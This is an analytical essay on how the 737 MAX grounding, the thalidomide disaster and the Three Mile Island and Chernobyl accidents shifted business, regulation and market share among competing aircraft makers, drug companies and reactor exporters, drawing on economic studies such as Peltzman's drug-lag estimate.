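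Airbus's full order book probably limited how many 737 MAX customers could switch to it. At the end of 2018 its backlog equalled more than nine years of production at that year's rate. It was also struggling to build the aircraft it had already sold, and in October 2019 it cut its delivery target for the year from at least 880 to about 860. Airlines that needed seats mostly kept older aircraft flying, leased other planes or cancelled flights.

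Airbus's full order book can't be the only reason so few airlines switched, however. Arianespace was also fully booked, and grounded as well, yet customers still signed up for later launch dates. If airlines had been desperate to leave Boeing in 2019, Airbus's new orders should have jumped even though its deliveries couldn't. Instead, its orders after cancellations rose only from 747 in 2018 to 768 in 2019. At Boeing, cancellations and switches to other models exceeded new orders by 87, after 893 net orders in 2018. Most of the business Boeing lost that year therefore didn't go to Airbus, even as orders for later delivery.

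A few airlines did switch. Flyadeal, a Saudi budget carrier, dropped its plan to buy up to 50 MAX jets in July 2019 and went to Airbus. But IAG, the owner of British Airways and a large Airbus customer, signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX jets in June 2019, while the aircraft was grounded. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020. Both presumably got good prices. Ryanair, like Southwest, had also built its business around the 737, and everyone expected the aircraft to return. For a long time, they expected it back within months. Then the pandemic cut air travel, and airlines no longer had the deadlines that make customers switch. Airbus's deliveries also fell by a third in 2020, so Boeing's figures for that year are weak evidence of the crashes' effect.

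Airbus's share of its combined backlog with Boeing rose from 56 percent in 2018 to over 60 percent in 2020, then slipped to 59 percent in 2025. Other causes must account for some of the remaining gain, including a long-range version of the A321 that Boeing had no plane to match. In 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus, 1,173 to 889. Its deliveries recovered more slowly, partly because of a separate failure. A panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, and the American regulator then capped production at 38 a month.

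Airbus took the lead in orders again in 2026, with 1,305 after cancellations by the end of October, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). It delivered 74 aircraft that month, and CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026* (2026) puts Boeing's total at 46. But Airbus still struggles to build aircraft as fast as it sells them. Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reports that Airbus delivered fewer aircraft in every year from 2020 to 2025 than in 2019, and that it needs to deliver a record 160 in December to reach its 2026 target of 870.

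### The missing third supplier

Unlike the launch market of the late 1980s, the airliner market of 2019 had no newcomers to take on extra customers. The closest was the C919, made by China's state-owned COMAC and similar in size to the 737 MAX, but it didn't carry paying passengers until May 2023. COMAC originally planned 75 deliveries for 2025 but made about 15, bringing the total to around 30, all to airlines in China. The head of Europe's aviation regulator said in April 2025 that approval there would take another three to six years, so the C919 is still essentially a domestic aircraft in 2026. It depends on American suppliers, as the Long March's customers once did. Its engines come from a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, and Washington suspended export licences for them for several weeks in 2025.

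An airline unhappy with Boeing in 2019 had no third supplier to turn to. It could wait about nine years for an Airbus or stay with Boeing, and most stayed. A satellite owner in 1987 faced a wait of about four years for an Ariane launch, which was short enough to accept, and when the wait grew too long, the owner could try Titan or Long March rockets. A rival with a full order book protects the maker that had the accident, but only while nobody else can enter the market, and unmet demand encourages new suppliers to enter.

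A rival's spare capacity also affects how long its gain lasts. Arianespace used its extra customers to order rockets in bulk and lower its costs, so it still had an advantage after the original contracts ran out. Airbus's factories were already busy, so the MAX grounding gave it hardly any extra A320s to spread its costs over.

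## New rules after a disaster and whom they favour: thalidomide

After the Comet, Challenger and 737 MAX accidents, the country that built the craft grounded it, and its own makers bore most of the cost. With thalidomide, the disaster and the strictest response happened in different countries. Grünenthal developed the sedative and first sold it in West Germany, and other companies sold it in Britain and elsewhere. The United States, where thalidomide had never gone on sale, passed the strictest new law in 1962. If strict rules help foreign rivals take over an industry, American drug companies should then have lost ground to competitors in countries with looser rules.

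### A German drug and an American law

Women who had taken thalidomide while pregnant gave birth to about 10,000 disabled children, most of them in Europe, according to Feick's *Catastrophes, regulation and interest accommodation*. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resisted pressure from inside and outside the agency to approve the drug. The FDA never rejected thalidomide, but was still reviewing it when the harm came to light, as the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) points out. Loose testing rules also allowed more than 1,200 American doctors to receive thalidomide for trial use, according to the National Academies' *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*. Some American women took the drug in these trials, and others got it abroad.

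Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that companies "market so many of their failures". Kefauver's bill was close to failing in Congress when the thalidomide disaster saved it.

Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, the company had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug. It also had to prove that the drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled" trials, and submit its plans for human tests. The FDA could change or stop those tests.

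Requiring proof that a drug works would have done little about thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented such a tragedy. The FDA's own response addressed the problem more directly. In August 1962, before Congress had passed the law, the agency ordered companies to test new drugs on animals before giving them to people, and to take special precautions when testing drugs for pregnant women. Because the order and the law came at almost the same time, it is hard to measure the effect of the law alone.

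Other governments moved more slowly. In 1964 Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, made up of independent academics. It demanded controlled trials and extensive documents, and the industry cooperated voluntarily. A stricter system followed in 1971. Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues, in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*, rank the United States and Britain as by far the strictest industrial countries, followed by the Netherlands, Switzerland and Scandinavia. West Germany, where the disaster began, was much less demanding, and France, Japan and Italy were especially undemanding. In many European countries the industry first lobbied to keep as much self-regulation as possible, but the American law eventually became the model there too.

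Weak rules could still put foreign companies at a disadvantage. Until 1967, a Japanese company could sell a drug without running new trials if another country had approved it and it was on an accepted official list of medicines. Foreign companies couldn't apply for Japanese approval at all. France required a "visa" for each drug and in practice granted it only to drugs made and tested in France.

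### Peltzman's estimate

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, counting only chemicals never sold there as medicines. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many would have appeared without the new law.

Peltzman, an economist, assumed that drug companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, and that this number depends on how many prescriptions Americans bought and how much they spent on doctors about two years earlier. (A new drug took roughly two years to develop at the time.) Each year the companies close part of the gap:

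new drugs this year = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already developed)

Peltzman estimated the equation from data for 1948 to 1962 and found that *k* was about 0.67, so if companies wanted 60 more drugs than existed, they would introduce about 40 that year. The equation accounted for 80 percent of the variation over that period. When he put in the figures for the years after 1962, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, but the actual average was 16. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

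He also compared what patients lost when good drugs never arrived with what they saved by not buying useless ones. The loss was much larger, and the net effect was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. But he left the law's effects on safety out of this paper, so the estimate omits the benefit people wanted because of thalidomide.

The forecast also depends on a recovery that never happened. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation follows that fall closely and then predicts a return to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s. The prediction may be right, but 15 observations are not many for estimating four coefficients.

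Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman had modelled only the demand for drugs, so his method would count any other change after 1962 as an effect of the law. The burst of discovery in the 1950s might have used up the easier opportunities, as the FDA argued. Better toxicology might have led companies to test for longer anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

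Comparing the United States with Britain partly tests whether the American law caused the decline, because British doctors were just as alarmed and British chemists had the same opportunities. In 1960 and 1961, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain. From 1966 to 1971 it introduced 0.52 times as many, a relative fall of 54 percent. Peltzman's equation puts the fall over those later years at about 66 percent. He thought the British comparison understated the law's effect, since most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales, and the law would have discouraged some of those drugs too. Causes common to both countries can't explain a relative fall of more than half, so the law was probably responsible for much of the decline, though perhaps not all.

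Developing a drug became much slower and more expensive after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. But development also slowed where the rules were weaker. *Pharmaceuticals in seven nations* (Chew, Teeling Smith and Wells, 1985), a report from an institute funded by the British drug industry, puts development time for new drugs at a group of West German companies at 2.3 to 5 years in 1964 and 9 to 13 years in 1981. By then researchers were also working more on chronic diseases, which need longer trials than infections do. A German company that wanted American sales had to satisfy the FDA as well, so the American rules may have slowed German research without any change in German law.

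### The drug lag

The delay in new medicines reaching American patients became known as the drug lag. Wardell and Lasagna compared Britain with the United States from 1962 through 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. For drugs available in both, they added up the years by which each country had been first, and Britain's total was twice the American total. The gap was wide for heart, lung and stomach drugs, but there was no clear difference for cancer drugs.

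Wardell and Lasagna also report a survey of doctors in Rochester, New York, who had heard of an average of 1.6 of the 12 drugs on the list. Only six of 45 relevant specialists knew of salbutamol, an asthma drug that British experts by then preferred to all other treatments of its type.

The American lag behind Britain grew. Among new drugs that reached both countries, 48 percent arrived in Britain first in the mid-1960s and 61 percent between 1968 and 1975, according to the National Academies. A 1980 congressional audit cited in the same study found that the average application took 23 months to approve in the United States and five in Britain. Britain was the other strict country, so high standards alone can't explain the difference. British reviewers relied on outside medical experts and talked informally with companies, while the FDA worked under pressure from Congress. The FDA commissioner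 said in 1974 that he could find no congressional hearing that had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug.

The drug lag did some damage to American drug manufacturing. American law barred companies from exporting a new drug made in the United States until the FDA had approved it, even to a country whose own regulator already had. This gave American companies a reason to build factories abroad. The FDA's reluctance to accept foreign trials as its main evidence hurt foreign companies more, because a company that had tested its drug in Europe often had to test it again in America.

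The effect on American companies' lead is less clear. Their share of sales among the world's major drug companies fell from 61 percent in 1959 to 35 percent in 1978, but American companies were losing share in almost every industry as Europe and Japan recovered from the war. Their share fell from 66 to 32 percent in chemicals and from 90 to 32 percent in metal manufacturing, and neither industry was subject to a law like Kefauver-Harris.

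The decline in the American share of drug research is harder to dismiss. Chew and colleagues put the American share of drug research spending in the seven main producing countries at 63 percent in 1964 and 37 percent by the mid-1970s. Their figures are in German marks, and the dollar lost about a third of its value against the mark between 1970 and 1975, so part of the fall only reflects exchange rates. But the share was already down to 50 percent in 1970, and the American share of chemical industry research fell by only about four points between 1967 and 1975. The National Academies' study concluded, by eliminating other explanations, that government policies were the likely cause. It attributed the decline to American policies that discouraged research and other countries' policies that attracted it, but could not determine how much each had contributed.

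Later evidence suggests that strict approval does little to drive drug companies away. Ahlering (2004), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment*, studied 20 global drug companies across 19 countries and found no relationship between the strictness of a country's approval process and how much they invested there, after allowing for other features of the market. Approval rules apply to foreign sellers too, so a company can't escape them by moving its laboratories.

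### Did strict rules help the countries that had them?

Some economists argue that strict rules eventually strengthened the American and British industries. Cockburn and colleagues make this argument about the United States. Before 1962, the FDA only judged the results at the end of a drug's development. Afterwards it took part from the first human tests, and firms had to invest much more in proving that their drugs worked. The cost discouraged new companies from entering and protected existing drugs from imitation. Until 1984, anyone selling a copy of a drug in the United States first had to run extensive human trials, even if the patent had expired. As a result, copies made up only 2 percent of the American drug market in 1980. High profits on established drugs attracted further investment in research.

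A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, supports one step in this argument. It examines what happened after 2017, when the American government made it easier to sell generic drugs. Many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that the change discouraged innovation, as the argument predicts, but that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation. Barriers to imitation can therefore help an industry's research and still leave patients worse off.

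The argument about Britain comes mainly from Lacy Glenn Thomas, whose 1994 study Cockburn and colleagues draw on. Thomas had worked with Grabowski on measuring the costs of the American law. After Britain tightened its rules in 1971, the number of new drugs launched there fell sharply. Several small, weak companies left the market, and there were fewer minor drugs meant only for British patients. The strongest companies turned to more ambitious drugs that they could sell around the world.

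The number of new drugs each country invented gives little support to the claim. The table, based on figures from Chew and colleagues, shows each country's percentage of the new substances that companies introduced anywhere in the world.

| Country of invention | 1961–65 | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | 1976–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| France | 18 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| West Germany | 16 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
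| Japan | 10 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Italy | 5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Britain | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| *New substances a year, worldwide* | 86 | 82 | 77 | 55 |

The American share of new substances worldwide was about a quarter at both the beginning and the end of the period. American inventors produced 101 new substances in each of the first two five-year periods, while the number of new drugs on sale to American patients stayed far below its 1950s level. The two counts use different definitions, and the worldwide count begins in 1961, after much of the fall in new drugs for Americans had happened. Still, they suggest that the strict rules did more to delay drugs for Americans than to stop American companies from inventing them.

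Britain, the other strict country, invented about one new substance in twenty throughout. Italy, with weak rules, nearly tripled its share.

But counting drugs gives equal weight to a worldwide success and an obscure local pill. Italian companies had less than 1 percent of the market in France, Britain and the United States in 1983. But of the world's 35 leading prescription drugs in 1995, British laboratories had discovered ten, more than those of any other country (cited in Godley, Buckley and Joseph, 2025, *Techno-nationalism and capability development in the global pharmaceuticals industry, 1918–1970*). Britain therefore invented few drugs but an unusual number of important ones, as Thomas's argument predicts.

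### France and West Germany as checks

France avoided thalidomide by luck, because its slow bureaucracy had not yet approved the drug. This left French companies well placed to gain if the disaster shifted business to unaffected rivals. Their share of new substances rose from 18 to 23 percent in the late 1960s but fell to 12 percent by the late 1970s. In 1983, French companies had about 3 percent of the West German and British markets and almost none of the United States market.

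Slow approval in France did not teach French companies to run the kind of trial that would persuade the FDA. In the mid-1960s, most new drugs that reached both France and the United States arrived in France later. But the French visa relied on testimony from an approved list of experts and gave individual examiners a good deal of discretion, which they could use to favour French companies.

Weak rules may explain why French drug companies were weak, but low drug prices explain it equally well. The French authorities kept prices so low that drug makers' pre-tax profits were 4 percent of output in 1982, compared with 13.6 percent in Britain and 18.8 percent in the United States. Companies with so little profit had little to spend on research, whatever their regulator demanded.

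West Germany is a bigger problem for the theory. Its rules were much weaker than the British or American ones, yet its companies stayed among the world's leaders. Their share of new substances fell from 16 to 11 percent after thalidomide but was back at 16 percent by the late 1970s. In 1982 West Germany exported more medicines than any other country except the United States. Customers don't appear to have avoided German drugs in general because of what Grünenthal had done.

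Pricing distinguishes the successful countries from the others better than the strictness of their rules does. American and West German companies could charge fairly high prices, and Britain rewarded companies that exported and did research. Japanese prices were also generally high, but the government fixed each drug's price for life while manufacturing costs kept falling, so old drugs could be the most profitable. Japanese companies therefore had little reason to invent new drugs or sell abroad, and in 1982 they exported only 2 percent of their output.

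### Causes that were already at work

German companies produced about 80 percent of the world's medicines before the First World War. Britain and the United States seized their patents and factories during the war and later put tariffs on their products. Godley and colleagues show that these measures mostly failed. Few American and British companies had enough research experience to use what their governments had seized, and Germany's technical lead had grown by the end of the 1930s.

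Making penicillin during the Second World War strengthened the American drug industry. The American government brought drug companies together, exempted them from competition law and insisted that they share what they learned about mass production. More than 20 companies built plants. Merck, one of the leaders, had 35 researchers in 1941 and more than 500 by 1945. Britain spent about as much public money but left its companies to coordinate themselves, and they didn't trust one another. The American companies then discovered the next generation of antibiotics and put the profits back into research. Between 1941 and 1963, they made 61 percent of the world's new patented drug discoveries.

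The lead had therefore passed from Germany to the United States by the early 1950s, a decade before the thalidomide disaster came to light in 1961. Neither the disaster nor the 1962 law can have caused that shift, though the law may have helped to preserve the American lead.

A rival explanation for Britain's rise is a 1957 agreement between the government and the drug companies on the prices the National Health Service would pay for medicines. The service would usually pay the average price that a drug earned abroad, but a company could charge more for a new treatment for three years to recover the cost of research done in Britain. Godley and colleagues regard this agreement as the decisive step because it rewarded companies for inventing drugs that foreigners would also buy, and gave them little for small variations on existing ones.

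British-owned companies increased their research spending from about £7 million in 1965 to £24 million in 1970. The stricter regime of 1971 came too late to cause that increase. The committee of 1964 might have contributed, since its demands made research more expensive and led several foreign companies to close or shrink their British laboratories. Companies with successful new drugs kept receiving the higher prices from the state and kept investing. Strict rules probably helped to clear out weaker firms, but the survivors could afford to become world leaders largely because of what the state paid them.

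The United States had large advantages of its own. Its government spent $2.2 billion on health research in 1972, more than ten times as much as the British or West German government. Cockburn and colleagues report that only five of the 21 most influential drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 had essentially no input from publicly funded research. American companies could also set their own prices and had strong patents, whereas Japan did not allow patents on medicines themselves until 1976, and Italy did not until 1978. But public money was just as plentiful in the 1970s, when the American share of drug research was falling, so it can't explain the timing on its own. Its largest effect came later, when genetic engineering grew out of university laboratories and American companies quickly adopted it. Cockburn and colleagues describe the American lead in medicines by the late 1990s as "indisputable".

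The American drug lag had also shrunk by then. In 1999 approval took an average of 11.7 months in the United States, according to figures Ahlering collected. Of the other 18 countries, only Denmark was faster, and reunified Germany took 30 months. The United States had shortened its waits while still requiring proof that a drug worked, the rule that thalidomide had helped to pass. Most of the long waits of the 1970s must therefore have come from how the FDA reviewed applications.

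## When fear spreads to the same technology abroad: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Thalidomide led governments to rewrite their drug laws, but patients kept buying medicines. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, many countries no longer wanted nuclear power at all, including some that had never had a serious accident.

At Three Mile Island, on March 28, 1979, a reactor core partly melted, but the thick building around it kept in nearly all of the radiation. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building, and its burning core released radioactive material for about nine days. Three Mile Island rates 5 and Chernobyl 7 on an international accident scale with a maximum of 7. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a seriously flawed Soviet design that no Western country used. Italian and Swedish reactors could not have failed in the same way, but this made little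 difference to how people felt about them.

### How an accident abroad stops a reactor at home

A reactor is easy to stop because a power company needs a site, a licence, loans and a friendly government for ten years or more, and opponents only have to block one of them. Often they only have to cause delay, because nearly all the cost of a reactor comes before it sells any electricity. A company that has borrowed $4 billion at 8 percent for a half-built plant pays $320 million in interest for each year of delay. Regulators can also change their requirements during construction, forcing the builder to redo finished work. Makarin and colleagues report that companies worldwide have abandoned 90 reactors during construction since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States.

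Chernobyl quickly changed opinion in Finland, where the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent and the share with a negative view rose from 32 to 44 percent. Sweden offers better evidence that the accident also changed votes, because rain dropped the fallout unevenly across the country. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared radioactive caesium in each municipality's soil with its votes for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens, even after he accounted for local views of nuclear power before the accident.

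Italy went furthest in retreating from nuclear power after Chernobyl. On March 20, 1986, five weeks before the accident, the government approved an energy plan that included large nuclear plants in Lazio, Piedmont, Lombardy and Puglia. After a referendum in 1987, it suspended the Piedmont project, shut down one working plant and began safety checks on another. Fear spreading from Chernobyl may not fully explain this retreat. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017), a history of four decades of Italian mismanagement, raises the suspicion that politicians knew the programme faced insurmountable obstacles and used the referendum as a way out. If so, the four planned plants might not have been built even without the accident.

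### Reactor growth after 1986

The most ambitious attempt to measure the damage is a 2024 paper by Makarin and colleagues, which is still preliminary. They collected yearly counts of operating reactors in the 34 countries that have ever had one. By a standard political-science score, 15 of these countries were democracies in 1985, and they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

The table gives their estimates of how much the yearly growth in each country's number of operating reactors changed after Chernobyl.

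| Method | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after comparison | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Allowing for national income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

In the simple comparison, the average democracy added 0.7 fewer reactors a year after 1986, while the other countries showed no decline. With the other two methods, the rate fell in both groups, but three or four times as much in the democracies. The democracies' rate fell more partly because they had been building much faster and so had more room to decline.

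The fall never reversed. Makarin and colleagues multiply 0.30 reactors by 34 countries and 38 years to estimate that the world would otherwise have had 389 more reactors, almost all of them in democracies. They estimate that the extra air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life, but warn readers not to take that figure literally. They don't estimate how many accidents the missing reactors would have caused.

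Like Peltzman's forecast for American drugs, this method attributes to the event the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. It also classifies each country by its political system in 1985. South Korea therefore counts as undemocratic throughout, although it became a democracy in the late 1980s and kept building reactors.

Makarin and colleagues think that fossil fuel interests turned public fear into policy, and they looked for evidence in the United States and Britain. Their American data cover votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more money from fossil fuel companies were less likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards, one extra unit on the paper's measure of donations was associated with an 8-point rise in the chance of an anti-nuclear vote. The change was larger on close votes. However, the companies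 could have been donating in response to the votes, since an oil company has good reason to support a politician who has already turned against nuclear power.

Donations from fossil fuel companies rose by about 40 percent relative to those from other firms in the 1986 election cycle, and were 49 percent higher over the following decade. These estimates are only just distinguishable from chance. The rise came mostly from more companies donating, while existing donors did not clearly give more. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, so oil companies had other reasons to seek help from Congress.

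Newspapers had less time to respond, because coverage of Chernobyl lasted only a few weeks. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising then. But among the three biggest daily papers in each state, those that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it. A paper with twice the share of such advertising printed roughly a fifth more of these articles. Makarin and colleagues used ChatGPT to decide which articles were anti-nuclear, and compared fossil fuel advertising with that of only about seventy other large companies because they were short of time.

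The British evidence is cleaner. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and coal miners had just lost a year-long strike against a government that wanted nuclear power to reduce its dependence on them. After Chernobyl, members sponsored by mining unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about 0.13 a month relative to other members. That is only about three extra speeches every two years, but the average for all members was 0.02 a month. Members sponsored by other unions showed no similar change, and those sponsored by mining unions did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public health doesn't explain the increase. However, Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and a central board made most of the decisions.

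This evidence makes it likely that competitors exploited the accident. It is much weaker evidence of how many reactors they stopped, because speeches in Parliament and newspaper articles can't be traced to particular cancelled plants. Qian did find in the 2023 version of the research that the slowdown was sharper in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, as one would expect if fossil fuel industries contributed to it.

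### Orders, starts and grid connections

In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok concluded from this research that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. The number of operating American reactors did rise steeply until 1986, even in the years after Three Mile Island, and then stopped rising. But a reactor begins operating many years after someone orders it.

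There are at least three ways to date a reactor: by when a power company orders it, when a builder pours the first concrete, or when the plant connects to the grid. These dates can be decades apart. Workers began building the Watts Bar 2 reactor in Tennessee in 1973, and it went on line 43 years later, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. A count of construction starts therefore places it more than four decades earlier than a count of grid connections does.

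American plans for new plants collapsed well before Chernobyl. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (Miller and Volpe, 2022) reports that companies planned to build 125 new plants in 1974, 64 in 1977 and 2 in 1984. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) finds that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) finds that construction starts around the world had been declining since 1975. The researchers work at a German economic institute and oppose new nuclear plants, but their opinion doesn't affect the count of starts.

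The American reactors that came on line in the early 1980s were mostly the products of a boom that had ended a decade earlier. Once the last of them were finished, the number of operating reactors would have levelled off with or without Chernobyl. This makes it hard to accept Makarin and colleagues' estimate that the United States would have had 173 more reactors without the accident. The country had 90 in 1985. To add 173 more, it would have needed companies that were planning almost no new reactors in 1984 to start ordering again on a scale not seen since the early 1970s.

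They had stopped partly because electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than power companies had expected, so many companies no longer needed the plants. Building also became far more expensive. Safety rules were one of the main reasons, so the effects of cost and fear are hard to separate. Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* describes the relationship between safety and cost as the central tension in the history of American commercial reactors. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that states with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, which suggests that local opposition raised the cost of reactors even without an accident.

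Three Mile Island worsened the decline in American reactor orders but can't have caused most of it, because most of the orders had already vanished before the accident. Mattsson (2014), in *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, an undergraduate thesis that compares six countries, notes that American companies stopped ordering new plants entirely after 1979. The accident looks decisive in the count of new orders, but it has no visible effect on the number of operating reactors.

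The case that Chernobyl had an effect rests on two other points. First, the number of operating reactors flattened almost at once. The construction delays that Qian found can explain this, but cancelled orders can't, because those reactors would not have been ready until the mid-1990s. Second, Chernobyl may have prevented a recovery. Industries often recover after a slump in orders, but in most of the West this one did not for about twenty years. How much of that was due to the accident depends on whether cheap natural gas and high building costs would have kept power companies from ordering reactors anyway. The statistics can't settle this, and *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of earlier statistical studies of the question.

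France was a democracy with 43 reactors in 1985, and it kept building after Chernobyl, so democracy alone doesn't explain how countries responded to the accident. Mattsson compares France with West Germany and attributes the difference mainly to France's centralised government and its dependence on imported energy. Centralisation gave opponents fewer places to block a project, and dependence on imports left governments with fewer alternatives to nuclear power.

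### The country whose reactor exploded

The Soviet Union had more to lose from Chernobyl than anyone else. It had to house evacuees, decontaminate land and modify its other RBMK reactors, and the clean-up eventually cost an estimated $68 billion in 2019 dollars. By the 1980s it had also overtaken the United States in reactor exports, though many of its customers were satellite states with little choice of supplier.

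For three years after Chernobyl, public fear had little effect on Soviet reactor building. Then protests spread across the Soviet republics. Miller and Volpe point out that large-scale opposition in Ukraine, where Chernobyl stands, began only in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev removed the republic's hardline chief and allowed more political freedom. Ukrainians had been just as close to the accident in 1987, but they had no means of acting on their fear. This comparison within one country is some of the best evidence that political freedom affects how much damage an accident does to an industry. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* adds that the 1989 protests were also large because opposing reactors had become a way of opposing Moscow.

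The protests halted the industry's expansion, and customers cancelled or postponed many of the reactors the Soviet Union was building abroad. Poland gave up a half-built plant of Soviet design at Żarnowiec in 1989. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Russian state had little money for reactors at home or abroad. It is impossible to say how much of the loss came from Chernobyl, because communist governments were also falling across eastern Europe in 1989.

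The fear faded fastest in some of the places that had suffered most. Independent Ukraine kept its reactors because it needed the electricity, and by the 2010s they supplied about half of its power. The Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre on the region, has remarked that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it. Belarus, the extreme case, received about 70 percent of the fallout, and in 1991 dealing with the accident took up 22 percent of its national budget. In 2012 it ordered two reactors from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, with a Russian loan of up to $10 billion. Both are now running, and in November 2025 the government decided to build a third.

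The Soviet Union never built an RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, outside its own borders. Its exports were mostly VVERs, which use pressurised water, as most Western reactors do. Rosatom therefore did not have to persuade these customers to accept the design that had failed. This put it in a better position than de Havilland, because the Comet was both the aircraft that had failed and the one de Havilland was selling abroad.

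### Why Moscow overtook Washington

The United States lost its lead in reactor exports too early for either accident to have been the cause. Its companies' share of reactor exports outside the communist world fell from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 39 percent in 1978–80, according to figures that Miller and Volpe cite. The first rivals to gain were American allies. West Germany won contracts in Brazil and Iran, and France began building reactors in South Africa.

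After India tested a nuclear bomb in 1974, Congress made nuclear exports harder with a 1978 law that required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection and to ask American permission before reprocessing fuel. Competing suppliers required less of their buyers. Domestic opposition also mattered, and it was strong long before Three Mile Island. In April 1973, President Nixon complained to his cabinet about "the whole wrap of red tape" around new plants and blamed "our environmentalist friends".

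Miller and Volpe's explanation rests on motive and capacity. During the Cold War, both superpowers used reactors to win allies, since a buyer depends on its supplier for fuel and maintenance for decades. After 1991 the United States had no rival and lost interest, but Russia later saw reactor sales as a cheap way to regain influence. Capacity differed because an authoritarian government can support a state-owned reactor company for decades without worrying much about voters, whereas American companies were private and American politicians had to answer to a public that had turned against nuclear power.

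Russian policy from 1999 fits this account. Vladimir Putin restored authoritarian rule, and in 2006 the government set aside $54 billion for the nuclear industry, including $17 billion to build 12 reactors abroad. Rosatom became a state corporation the next year. Between 1990 and 2020, Russia exported 16 power reactors and the United States exported 6. Four of the American reactors went to China under a deal in which Westinghouse also transferred the technology.

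Russia's main selling point was financing. It lent Bangladesh 90 percent of the $12.65 billion cost of its first plant and promised Egypt $25 billion towards a $30 billion one, according to Sorge and colleagues. In Jordan, where Russia offered no substantial funds, the project failed. Rosatom also supplies fuel, trains staff and takes back spent fuel, which Miller and Volpe say democratic suppliers are unwilling to do. Russia stopped taking back spent fuel in the 1990s, when it was more democratic.

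Two countries make a small sample, though, and much else changed in Russia along with its political system. The democratic 1990s were also years of economic collapse, and the authoritarian 2000s brought high oil prices and a full treasury. Mattsson cites a 2013 statistical study by Gourley and Stulberg in which the type of government had no significant effect on whether countries developed nuclear power. Dependence on imported energy, the size of the economy and earlier nuclear investment all had significant effects. The study covered which countries build reactors, not which ones sell them, so it doesn't directly contradict Miller and Volpe, but it should lower confidence that authoritarian rule is the main cause.

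Public ownership may matter as much as authoritarian rule in winning reactor exports. South Korea, by then a democracy, won a contract in 2009 for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates through a government-controlled company, and public money covered $18.7 billion of the $28.2 billion cost. Miller and Volpe's theory likewise ranks democracies with state-owned companies ahead of those with private companies, though behind authoritarian exporters.

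### Who builds reactors now

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94 percent of the reactors on which construction began in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. Of 52 reactors started since 2017, 25 were Chinese designs and 23 were Russian, according to an earlier IEA count in *A new era for nuclear energy beckons*.

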